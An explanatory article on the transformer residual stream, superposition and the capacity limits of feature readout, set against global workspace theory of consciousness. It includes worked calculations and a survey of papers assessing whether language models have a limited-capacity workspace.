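# Residual-stream width, superposition and the capacity of a workspace in language models

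## The residual stream, superposition and the idea of a limited workspace

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Between input and output, the model keeps its working state in vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers, with one vector for each piece of the text. Researchers call such a vector the residual stream. The model's designers choose the vector's length, called the width of the model, before training, and it stays the same however simple or complex the text is.

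Global workspace theory, which psychologists and neuroscientists developed to explain human consciousness, also describes a shared medium through which specialised processes exchange information, and which can hold very little at a time. This similarity raises the question of whether the width of the residual stream limits how many items a language model can use at once. The width alone does not answer this, because a vector can carry more separate items than it has numbers, which is called superposition, and an item can be present in a vector while most of the network makes no use of it.

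### How a transformer passes information along

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For the token at each position, it looks up a starting vector of d numbers, where d is the width. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020).

A layer has two parts. The attention heads come first: each head takes information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds a result to the vector at the current one. The second part, the MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each position separately. It feeds the vector through a large bank of artificial neurons and adds what they compute. For one position, then, a layer does this:

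new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

Since each layer only ever adds, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything that the earlier layers produced. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built an influential description of the transformer on this fact. They treat the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. A layer "reads" by linear projection, which means that it multiplies the vector by a matrix that responds to some directions in the d-dimensional space and ignores others. It "writes" by adding a vector that lies along directions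 of its own. (A rescaling step comes before each reading; Elhage and colleagues fold it into the matrices.)

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, what layer 3 writes is still there at layer 40 unless some layer in between has added its negative. Layer 40 can therefore read layer 3's output directly, and researchers can work out how strongly it does so from the product of the two layers' matrices. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and heads delete information, because their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and compared this to memory management in a computer.

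Different messages can share the residual stream by occupying different subspaces, or sets of directions. A single attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write without interfering with each other's output. *Talking Heads*, a study of two trained language models, found that the models write features into low-dimensional subspaces and later layers read them from there.

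The residual stream is nonetheless crowded. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of the midpoint of a 50-layer model, where the 25 layers on each side contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Everything the lower layers pass to the upper ones at a given token position has to fit into a vector of d numbers.

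### Features as directions

Each of the d numbers need not mean anything on its own. Rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, would change the numbers entirely without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. A feature is a property that the model represents as a direction in the residual stream, such as "this word is plural" or "the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge". In the classic example from older work on word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen".

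*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) expresses this idea as a formula. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and strength x₁, feature 2 has direction W₂ and strength x₂, and so on, the vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … A later component can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction, which measures how far the vector extends along it. When all the directions are at right angles, each readout returns the feature's exact strength because the other features contribute nothing to it.

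A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a model represents more than d features by using directions that are only close to perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, it slightly changes the readouts of others.

The smallest instructive case has three features, A, B and C, in a vector of two numbers. Their directions lie 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. Each active feature below has strength 1.

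| Active features | Vector | Readouts of A, B, C | Readouts with negative values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the raw readouts of B and C are negative when they should be zero. A component that sets negative values to zero, as many artificial neurons do, removes this error, so two numbers have carried one of three features without loss. When A and B are both active, the readouts still show which two features are present, but each comes out at half its true strength. A component that reads only along A's direction gets 0.5, the same value it would get from A alone at half strength. When C is active too, the three contributions cancel, and the vector is the same as if no feature were active.

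For the middle row, someone who had all three raw readouts, and knew that at most two features were active and none could be negative, could solve for the true strengths of 1 and 1. The vector still contains the information, but the simple readout distorts it. Even in two dimensions, the amount of information a vector stores can differ from the amount an ordinary component can extract.

The overlap of −0.5 in a plane is very large. A space of thousands of dimensions has a great many directions that overlap only slightly, so one active feature disturbs the others only slightly. Sparsity keeps this arrangement workable, as Elhage and colleagues stress in the toy-model paper. If each feature is absent most of the time, few are present together, so they interfere little. In their experiments, small networks showed superposition when the features were sparse and none when they were dense.

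People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as having more linearly represented features than dimensions. Neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, if two features in a two-dimensional space are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the coordinate axes, both coordinates respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as dimensions and the features don't interfere.

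### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. As Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, the brain contains many specialised processors, each working locally on its own kind of task, and a perceptual content becomes conscious only when it reaches other processors across the brain, which the theory calls broadcasting. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed a mechanism in which neurons with long-range connections select one piece of information, amplify it and make it available for memory, speech and action. This workspace has a small capacity. In his Collège de France course *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?* (2026), Dehaene lists as one of the theory's main predictions that a person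 can consciously process only one mental object at a time, while any other has to wait. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* describes the limit more loosely, saying that conscious experience carries "only a small number of items at any given moment".

The prediction that a workspace holds one item differs from the prediction that it holds a few, so its capacity is not precisely defined even before anyone applies the idea to a machine. The claim that this capacity is limited concerns access, meaning which information a system can use for report, reasoning and the control of action. Whether such access is all there is to subjective experience is disputed, but one can ask about capacity without settling that.

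The theory separates information that the brain merely processes from information that is generally available, and good evidence supports this separation. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, describe experiments in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before it, the experimenters flashed another number, so briefly and so well masked that participants did not consciously see it. The hidden number still sped up their answers, more so the closer it was to the visible one, and it produced measurable activity in the motor cortex before they responded. The brain had worked out the hidden number's meaning and begun to act on it, but people in masked experiments of this type cannot use such information strategically. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that information becomes conscious only if the brain also amplifies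 and sustains the activity until many other processes can draw on it.

### Four quantities

Discussions of how much a residual stream "holds" tend to run together four different numbers.

The width, d, is the length of the vector. Anyone can read it off the design of the model.

The repertoire, N, is the number of features the model can represent, including the great majority that are absent at any given moment. A model with a feature for each of a hundred thousand people has a large repertoire even if no text mentions more than three of them together. The superposition hypothesis is that N exceeds d, the width of the residual stream.

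The active count, k, is the number of features present in a single vector. In the wheel example, d stays at 2 and N stays at 3, while k rises from 1 to 3 down the rows of the table. The readouts get worse as k increases.

The last quantity is the number of available contents, meaning things the vector represents in a form that many later parts of the model can use for report or reasoning. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of research on its Claude models, gives an example. The researchers gave Claude separate prompts asking for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. In each case they replaced the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" and changed nothing else, and Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Four different computations used the same representation, so "France" is an available content. A feature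 that only one later neuron reads, perhaps to keep track of punctuation, adds as much to k as "France" does but doesn't add to the number of available contents.

Whether a workspace is limited depends on how many contents are widely available at once. Neither d nor N determines this number, and k is only a loose guide to it, because in principle all the active features could be widely available, or almost none. The full paper on Claude, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, finds about 25 word-linked directions meaningfully active at a time. These account for at most a tenth of the variation in the vector, so most of what the residual stream carries lies outside the set that the researchers compare to a workspace. Contents and features also need not match one to one. A thought such as "the red cup is to the left of the blue one" presumably takes several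 features, and a cluster of related features may amount to one idea.

Width affects the number of available contents only through the other quantities. A wider vector lets the model represent the same repertoire along directions that overlap less, so more features can be active before the readouts become unreliable. This leaves room for more available contents, provided that later components have learned to read them. But training determines how large the repertoire grows, the text and the task determine how many features are active, and the learned weights determine which directions many components respond to. Doubling the width could therefore leave the number of available contents unchanged. Similarly, finding very few available contents in a model would not show that its width was the cause.

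"At once" also needs some care, because a count of what one vector holds can differ widely from a count for the whole text. A transformer has a residual stream at every position, and attention can retrieve information from earlier positions, so content missing from the current vector may still be available.

### Hard ceilings and graded limits

Even if we knew how many contents a workspace can hold, the number alone would not show whether the limit is a hard ceiling or a graded one. Under a hard ceiling, contents do not interfere with each other until the workspace is full, and then a new one either cannot enter or must displace another. If the limit is graded, each additional content makes all of them slightly less accurate, and the limit is the point where they become too inaccurate for the purpose.

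The neural version of workspace theory describes a strict capacity limit. Mashour and colleagues use "ignition" for the moment when content enters the workspace. The workspace neurons that code for that content suddenly activate, and the remaining workspace neurons are inhibited, which keeps competing content out. Dehaene uses this to explain the attentional blink, the failure to see a second stimulus that appears shortly after a first. While the first stimulus occupies the workspace, the second may not get in. The model predicts that the observer either sees the second stimulus or misses it, with no half-seen state in between.

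Interference in a shared vector looks like the opposite case. When B joined A in the plane, both stayed, at half strength. With a larger d and smaller overlaps, the loss per added feature would be far smaller but of the same kind.

The two kinds of limit are harder to tell apart by behaviour than these definitions suggest, because a threshold can turn a gradual loss into an abrupt one. Suppose a later component acts on a feature only when its readout exceeds 0.6. When A is present alone, its readout is 1 and the component acts on it. When A and B are both present, each has a readout of 0.5 and the component acts on neither. An observer who saw only the behaviour would report a capacity of exactly one, though no slot was full and no content displaced another. To find out which kind of limit applies, one has to measure how accurately existing contents survive as each new one is added.

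## Whether a fixed-width vector counts as a bottleneck: arguments from the architecture

The design of a transformer fixes how many numbers the model keeps at each position and which components can read them or add to them. Some claims about capacity, including the claim that the residual stream is a bottleneck, follow from this design regardless of what the model has learned.

In global workspace theory, "bottleneck" has a fairly specific meaning. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, whose article *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* presents a method for assessing AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness, stated in 2023 that the workspace must have less capacity than the combined capacity of the processes that feed it, called modules. Because the modules produce more than the workspace can take, the system also needs an attention mechanism that selects what gets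 in. A transformer would therefore have to show both this limit on capacity and a selection that the limit makes necessary.

### More neurons than dimensions

The argument for a bottleneck starts from the fact that the components at one position can communicate only through the d numbers in that position's residual stream. If d is 10,000, a layer with the usual four neurons per dimension has 40,000 neurons, so the first 25 layers have a million. All of them add their results to the same 10,000 numbers. Elhage and colleagues call such vectors "bottleneck activations" and expect them to be unusually hard to interpret.

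Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed direction to the stream, so the step from a million neuron activations to 10,000 numbers is a linear map. This map sends at least 990,000 independent directions to zero. If we could set the neurons freely, we could change their activations along any of those directions without changing the vector, and no later layer could detect the difference, however well trained it was.

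But all 40,000 neurons in a layer compute their activations from the same 10,000 numbers, so their activity contains no information beyond what is in those numbers. An MLP puts that information into a more usable form (it may turn "the capital of France" into "Paris"). New information reaches a position only through attention, from other positions. In the usual design, the heads of one layer together bring in about d numbers, where d is the width of the stream. Over 25 layers that makes 25d, plus the d numbers of the starting vector, so the stream at layer 25 has to absorb at most about 26 times its own width. The figure of 100, the ratio of neurons to stream dimensions, measures how many computed results compete for space.

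The ratio also doesn't depend on width. With 4d neurons in each layer, L layers contain 4Ld neurons, and dividing by d leaves 4L. A 50-layer model has a ratio of 100 at its midpoint whether its vectors have 500 dimensions or 50,000. If the ratio measured how tight the workspace was, widening a model would never loosen it, and adding layers would always tighten it. The ratio also counts every neuron that could write to the stream, including those that are inactive on the current text.

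### The stream is as wide as its input

The residual stream has the same width throughout the model. In their 2023 assessment of language models, Butlin and colleagues questioned whether this width creates a bottleneck, since the input to the whole system is equally wide.

The vector's fixed width is not a bottleneck at entry to the model. The starting vector only has to identify one token out of a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, which takes about 17 bits, and ten thousand numbers are far more than enough for that. Elhage and colleagues found that models' starting vectors were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, and that the matrix that produces the final scores also used only a small fraction. Most of the stream is therefore free at the start for the layers to write to.

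However, the theory places its bottleneck between the modules and the workspace, so the width of the raw input is irrelevant. An MLP expands the vector to 4d activations, then shrinks it to d when the result returns to the stream. Butlin and colleagues accept that the stream has fewer dimensions than the attention and MLP layers that read from it and write to it, and they treat this as the beginning of a case for a workspace.

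The stream is no narrower than its input but is narrower than the components that write to it, so whether it counts as a bottleneck depends on what one takes the modules to be. Butlin and colleagues see a more fundamental problem. In global workspace theory, a processor in the brain sends information to the workspace and receives information back. In a transformer, layer 10 never receives what layer 30 adds at the same position, because the computation runs through the layers once, in one direction. If each module belongs to a particular layer, nothing is broadcast to all of them, but if a module can extend over many layers, the modules are no longer clearly separate from the stream that is supposed to connect them. They conclude that the case for transformer language models having any of the workspace indicators is relatively weak. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024)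 is somewhat more favourable, since it describes attention heads as compressing information into parts of the stream that are "globally available for downstream layers", though only within a single pass through the model.

The lack of modules matters more to the question of capacity than the lack of a loop. A limit on how much later layers can use at once would still count in a system without a loop. But researchers can't test the condition that a workspace be smaller than its modules combined until someone specifies which components count as modules.

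### No content is kept out

A layer can add any vector it computes to the residual stream, however much is already there, because the design has no slots that could fill up and no gate that could keep a vector out. In global workspace theory, by contrast, the workspace has little room, so contents compete to enter it and stay there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, give the example of binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and people experience one image and then the other, never both together. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) use the limit to explain why people absorbed in a task can fail to see someone walk past in a gorilla suit.

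Two parts of the standard transformer produce some competition. One is the attention head, which distributes weights that add up to one over the current and earlier positions, so more weight for one position means less for the rest. This limits what a single head can bring into the stream, but it doesn't keep anything out, because a layer has many heads and each sets its own weights.

Features also weaken each other slightly, even when their directions don't overlap, because the stream is rescaled before each reading. Suppose the rescaling always brings the vector to the same length. A single feature would account for the whole length, but four equally strong features at right angles would each be half as large as they would be alone, since four components of one half give a total length of one. In a large model this effect is probably small for any one feature, because the rest of the vector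 mostly determines the total length. The rescaling also doesn't remove any of the features it weakens.

A model could also learn selection. Nothing in the architecture prevents training from producing components that suppress one content when another is present, and the neurons that seem to erase parts of the stream show that the weights can at least do something of this kind. A trained model may therefore have a gate even though the design doesn't include one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, accordingly treats the recent measurements on Claude as a partial answer to the worry that transformers have no competition over a limited-capacity bottleneck. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the source of those measurements, is more cautious. It reports some degree of competition but leaves open whether this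 resembles the sharp competition for entry to the workspace in the brain.

A machine may also not need to exclude any information. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that human brains need a selective clearing-house because too much information would overload them, whereas a high-capacity AI system might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without one. If he is right, a language model could have the broad availability that the theory associates with consciousness without the small capacity. That would be a reason to revise the theory's requirements, but it would not settle how much information a given model can make available.

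### One stream for every position

The calculation so far concerned a single position, but a model has a residual stream for every token it reads. For a document of 100,000 tokens and a width of 10,000, the vectors at each layer contain a billion numbers. The current position can draw on all of them through attention. On this view, the capacity of one vector understates how much information the model can use.

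This is the strongest of the objections, because it removes the need to keep everything in one place. If a text mentions forty people, the vector at the last word only has to contain enough information for some attention head to find the relevant person, not a record of all forty. Different heads can look up different things in the same layer, and a later layer can use the results for further lookups.

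An attention head can bring back only a limited amount of information from earlier positions. It first multiplies each earlier vector by a matrix that reduces it to, say, 128 numbers. It then averages these reduced vectors using its attention weights, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the current stream. The output therefore has the same size whether the head has drawn on one position or a thousand. If a head gives equal weight to a position that represents "red" and one that represents "blue", its output contains half of each and doesn't show which came from where unless the vectors themselves carry that information. To keep the two apart, the model has to use separate heads, layers or directions within the 128 numbers. All the heads of a layer together still add about d numbers to a vector of d numbers, no matter how long the document is.

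A small experiment is consistent with retrieval having its own limits. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) tested a much simplified transformer on the N-back task, in which the model compares the current item with the one N steps earlier. Its accuracy fell as N grew. Attention was critical to good performance, but the paper also identifies it as the source of the capacity limit. It is unclear how far this result applies to large language models, and the task mainly tests whether a model can find one past item among others, not whether it can hold many items in the same vector.

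The order of the layers also limits what attention can read. A head in layer 10 can read only what earlier positions had computed by the time they reached layer 10. If an earlier position computes something useful only in layer 30, layer 10 at the current position can't use it, though layer 31 can. The model can get round this by putting the result into words, because each word it produces becomes a new input to the first layer.

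Most importantly, the MLP at each position takes only that position's vector as input, and the scores for the next token come from the final vector at one position. When an MLP's computation depends on several things together, such as whether a budget covers a price after a discount, the vector must contain all of them in some form when the MLP runs. If an earlier position has already combined two of them, the vector needs only the result in place of those two. Information that the model only has to look up later can stay at other positions until then.

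Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite a distinction from the neural version of the theory that may help decide which vectors count as being in the workspace. A memory that a person is attending to can set off further processing, such as rotating a mental image, whereas a memory that is only in storage just preserves an earlier result. Relative to the current position, the vectors at other positions look more like storage, because their contents affect its MLP only after an attention head has fetched them. The analogy is loose, because all positions run their own computations in parallel when a model reads a prompt, so the "stored" vectors are also being processed. The whole context is the right thing to count when asking what the model can draw on, but a single vector is the right thing to examine when asking what it can combine in one step at one position.

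### How one checklist rates the limit

Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), in the January preprint *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, turn the theory into six markers and rate current systems on each. Their marker for limited capacity has three parts. Only k items can enter the workspace in each update cycle. Admitting some items systematically prevents others from having comparable influence. When there are too many candidates, the system prioritises them by some policy, such as relevance to the goal, instead of degrading arbitrarily.

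To find the marker in a system, an assessor would look for an explicit bound that the system enforces, and for performance that breaks down under overload in the way expected of a bottleneck. Changing the size of the bound should also change the load at which performance starts to break down. The marker excludes limits on input length, queues in the surrounding software, and cases where the latest item simply overwrites the one before.

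They rate the transformer core "Weak" on this marker for all four model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) because it has no explicit rule for admitting k items. They have high confidence in the first three ratings. In some models, a routing mechanism activates only certain blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. The authors don't count this as a capacity limit, because it selects which computations to run and doesn't restrict what the stream contains.

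They also rate complete products, with tools and memory attached, and "ensembles" that combine language-model calls with a shared store and a control program.

| System | What could limit the workspace | Rating for limited capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer core, all four families | No explicit bound on what enters the residual streams | Weak |
| The same models with tools and memory | No explicit bound on the shared conversation state | Weak |
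| Sibyl | A compressed shared store without a stated bound | Weak |
| MindOS | A working memory without a stated bound | Partial |
| MAGUS | A fixed maximum of candidates kept at each search step | Strong |
| CogniPair | One module's output broadcast in each cycle | Strong |
| Proposed language agent with a workspace | A limited set of entries that win a competition | Strong |

These ratings depend on the definition. A medium that takes in everything and represents it less and less accurately would fail all three parts of that definition, however severe its limit was in practice. A "Weak" rating for the transformer core is therefore evidence against a workspace with a fixed number of places, but little evidence about whether a vector can hold many contents accurately. The ratings for commercial models are also inferences from the general transformer design and public documentation, made without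 examining the models' internal activity. On the high scores in the lower rows, the paper notes that the designers of all five ensembles set out to build something like a global workspace.

Whether vector width counts as a bottleneck also depends on what is called the workspace. Tait, Rode and Bensemann treat a transformer's whole sequence of residual streams, one for each token, as the candidate. This sequence grows with the text, so on their reading the width of a vector could never be the workspace's capacity. The only fixed limit would be the maximum input length, which their own rules exclude.

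The last row of the table is the architecture that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to act over time and keeps a written record of its perceptions, beliefs, desires and plans. They would add a central workspace and a competition that decides which few of these representations enter it and are sent to all the modules. The limit would then be in the program around the language model. An entry might be a whole sentence about what the agent wants to do next, which the model would represent with many features across many tokens when reading it. A programmer could change the number of entries without changing the model's width.

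### Models with a deliberately narrow workspace

Other researchers have put the bottleneck inside the neural network. Butlin and colleagues describe a system by Goyal and colleagues in which several modules compete, through an attention mechanism, to write to a shared space whose contents then go to every module. Such designs are usually meant to reduce computation. In an ordinary transformer with 1,000 positions, each position is compared with itself and every earlier one, which makes about half a million comparisons per head and layer. With a workspace of eight places, each position would need eight comparisons to write and eight to read, or 16,000 in all. This reduction is possible only because the positions no longer have direct access to each other, so information that doesn't get into the eight places can't reach other positions. It is less clear whether the result is a workspace in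 the full sense, since the modules in these experiments handled tokens or parts of an image and were hardly specialised.

VanRullen and Kanai proposed an architecture that narrows the representation itself. Specialised networks for different kinds of input and output each have their own internal code, and a shared space translates between the codes. This space has a smaller capacity than all the codes combined, and an attention mechanism decides what the space broadcasts according to the task. The proposal did not include a working system.

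Perceiver, an architecture from 2021, uses attention to feed large inputs into a much smaller internal space, where it does most of its processing. It achieves good results on language, images and video. *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition* (2023) cites tests on working memory and selective attention as showing that Perceiver implements global workspace theory. Butlin and colleagues disagree. They accept that Perceiver arguably has the bottleneck, but object that its input modules generally receive nothing back from the central space and that only one output module acts on the space's contents in any given trial.

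These designs limit capacity in two ways. In the system by Goyal and colleagues, modules compete to write to the workspace, which restricts its content directly. Butlin and colleagues consider a small number of dimensions the simplest way to limit a workspace, but because of superposition, this restricts the number of contents only indirectly. Without competition, a narrow space could still take in everything and represent it poorly.

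An engineer can also change the size of a purpose-built workspace without changing the modules, and so test whether the workspace limits performance. Transformer width is harder to test cleanly because, in the usual design, widening the stream also enlarges the MLPs and the starting vectors, and the new model has to learn all its features again. If the wider model handled more things at once, the cause could be the extra dimensions, the larger MLPs or a better set of features.

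## How many features a vector can store, return and compute with: the mathematics

The transformer has no built-in gate that keeps features out of the residual stream, so any limit set by the stream's width must come from interference. How soon interference matters depends on what later components do with the vector. A vector of 4,096 numbers can hold an enormous number of feature directions, but a simple readout can reliably pick out only a few dozen active features from a repertoire of a million. If the next layer has to combine features as well as detect them, the number is even smaller.

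### Room for directions

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, d. Random choice is enough to find them. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 1/64, or 0.016, when d is 4,096. The chance that its size exceeds a tolerance t falls roughly as e^(−dt²/2), so much larger values are very rare. N vectors form about N²/2 pairs, so as long as N stays below about e^(dt²/4), probably no pair has a dot product larger than t in size.

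With 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.2, this allows about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions, and doubling the width squares that number. Researchers who study superposition usually credit the result to the 1984 Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. A model with a million features needs far fewer directions than the result allows. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two would be about 0.11.

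A cleverer arrangement could lower the worst overlap, but only to a floor known as the Welch bound. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give it as follows: among N directions of length 1, at least one pair must overlap by

√( (N − d) / (d(N − 1)) )

or more. For three directions in a plane this is 0.5, the overlap of the three directions at 120 degrees. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions it is 0.0156, almost exactly the typical overlap of random directions. The squares of all the overlaps also have a minimum sum, which means that no arrangement can bring the average squared overlap more than 0.4% below its random value. Training therefore can't make a million directions overlap less across the board. It can, however, affect which pairs overlap, and two features that never occur together can overlap heavily without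 doing harm.

The survey also describes a measure that assigns each feature a share of a dimension. For directions of length 1, the share is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. Each of the three directions at 120 degrees gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. The shares can't add up to more than d, so a million features in 4,096 dimensions get at most about 0.004 of a dimension each on average. The measure describes how crowded the space is, but not how accurately a component can read a feature from it.

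### Reading active features back

The combined interference from other active features can cause a component to misread a feature. Suppose a vector is the sum of k active features, each with strength 1 and a random direction. A component reads one feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction, and treats the feature as present if the result is above one half.

The readout of an inactive feature should be 0, but each of the k active features adds an overlap of typical size 1/√d. These overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows with √k, not k. The readout of an inactive feature therefore has a standard deviation of √(k/d).

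A false alarm happens when this error exceeds one half, which is ½√(d/k) standard deviations. The tail of the bell curve falls off as e^(−z²/2) at z standard deviations, so the chance of a false alarm is below e^(−d/(8k)). If components check N features in this way, they produce fewer than N·e^(−d/(8k)) false alarms on average. That bound reaches 1 when

k = d / (8 ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For d = 4,096 and N = 1,000,000, this gives k ≈ 37. The table uses the same assumptions with the exact tail of the bell curve. Its figures, like all those for this example, are calculations and not measurements of a model.

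| Active features (k) | Standard deviation of one readout | Expected false alarms among a million candidates | Expected number of active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.095 | 0.07 | under 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | under 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12,000 | 2.3 |

At k = 100 the readouts still detect nearly every active feature, but they also flag about 690 inactive ones, so only about one in eight of the flagged features is active. At k = 200 the fraction falls to about one in sixty.

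The limit is gradual, with no threshold at 37 features. A 38th feature raises the standard deviation of each readout by just over 1%. False alarms increase steeply because the components check a million candidates, and even a tiny increase in the chance of an error at each one adds up. Someone who counted only the vectors read without any errors could easily mistake this gradual limit for a hard one.

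Mathematicians have proved versions of this rule. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the exact width at which readouts from random directions become reliable, in the limit where k and the ratio of N to k both grow large. For a threshold of one half, the width is 8k ln(N − k), nearly the same formula. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove a guarantee with the same factor of 8 for any set of directions that covers the space evenly and has small overlaps. At finite sizes their guarantee is more conservative, and in the worked example it covers only about 16 active features, even with the smallest overlaps that the Welch bound permits and a 1% allowed chance of any error.

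The best threshold is also higher than one half. A million inactive features can cause false alarms, but only k active ones can be missed, so it is better to raise the threshold and accept a higher risk of misses. Li and colleagues' formula gives a best single threshold of about 0.65 in this example, which raises the limit from 37 to about 62 active features.

The calculation assumes that all active features are equally strong and that the vector contains nothing else. In general, interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so one feature of strength 5 interferes with the others as much as 25 features of strength 1. Weak features are easily lost, and one with a strength of 0.3 usually stays below the threshold even when little else is active.

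### Wider vectors, larger repertoires and fewer candidates

Width affects the limit much more than the number of learned features does. Doubling d to 8,192 doubles the limit from 37 to 74, while doubling N to two million lowers it only from 37 to 35, because the limit depends on the logarithm of N. A model can therefore learn many more features with only a small drop in the number it can use together, provided that they are rarely active.

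The number of candidates a component has to distinguish matters more. Suppose a component only has to detect which of 100 countries the text mentions. The active features can still come from the whole repertoire of a million and interfere as before, but there are only 100 chances of a false alarm instead of a million. Replacing N with 100 in the formula gives k ≈ 111. A component that reads one feature is wrong about 1.2% of the time even with 200 features active. A vector can therefore have too many active features to list them all reliably and still serve most of the components that use it.

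Readouts must be more accurate if later layers use the strength of each feature and not only its presence. Halving the permitted error cuts the limit on k to a quarter. To keep all million readouts within 0.25 of their true values, k has to stay below about 9.

An attention head that first reduces the vector to 128 numbers can read far fewer active features at once. If it treated all features alike, its limit under the formula would be about one active feature out of a million candidates, or three out of 100. In practice, a head can avoid much of this interference by learning a projection that ignores most features, but it can then retrieve only certain kinds of content.

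### Combinations that interfere badly

All these limits apply to a typical set of active features, where positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Some sets cause much more interference. With a million random directions, eight active features can be enough to make an inactive ninth look active, if their directions are the eight closest to its own.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear readouts can be accurate for every possible set of k features out of N if the vector's width is of the order of k² ln N. They also prove that the width must be at least of the order of (k²/ln k)·ln(N/k), so no arrangement can do much better. When all the overlaps have the same sign, interference grows with k rather than √k, so the vector has to be k times wider to compensate. The required width still grows nearly quadratically with k if each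 readout has an activation function and an adjustable threshold. The number of features a vector can store is still exponential in its width, because N appears only inside the logarithm.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same contrast. Their guarantee allows k to grow almost in proportion to d for typical sets, but only in proportion to √d for worst-case sets. They can calculate the worst-case limit exactly when every pair of directions overlaps by the Welch bound, which is the most even arrangement possible. If such an arrangement of a million directions existed in 4,096 dimensions, 32 active features would always be safe. With random directions, whose largest overlap is 0.11, only up to four active features are guaranteed to be safe.

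Real text activates related features together rather than at random. If the features activated by a page about cooking have similar directions, they interfere with one another more than the worked example assumes. But training may separate the directions of features that often occur together, which would reduce the interference. The figure of 37 could therefore be too high or too low for a real model of this size, even one with exactly a million features.

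### Solving for all the features together

The readouts so far test each feature separately. A more powerful method is to look for a small set of features whose sum reproduces the entire vector. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering signals from fewer measurements than they have components, uses this approach. Solving for the true strengths of A and B in the two-dimensional example was a small case of this approach.

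Trying every possible set would take far too long. A practical method instead picks, from all the combinations of features that add up to the observed vector, the one with the smallest total strength. If few features are active and the directions are suitable, this combination is exactly the right one. According to Li and colleagues, Donoho and Tanner showed in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* that the method recovers a typical set of k features with nonnegative strengths if d is about 2k ln(N/k). A related method, the Lasso, balances the accuracy of the sum against the total strength and needs a width of about 2k ln(N − k).

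| Method of reading a vector of width 4,096 | Approximate limit on k | Value for a million features |
|---|---|---|
| Separate readouts, threshold at one half | d / (8 ln N) | 37 |
| Separate readouts, best single threshold | d / (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln N))² | 62 |
| Lasso | d / (2 ln N) | 148 |
| Smallest total strength | d / (2 ln(N/k)) | about 250 |
| Solving for strengths when the active features are already known | d | 4,096 |

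The formulas in the middle rows are exact only in the limit of very large spaces, so their values are only approximate at this size. The last row is the upper limit set by linear algebra. A vector of d numbers gives d equations, which can determine at most d unknown feature strengths, even if we already know which features are active.

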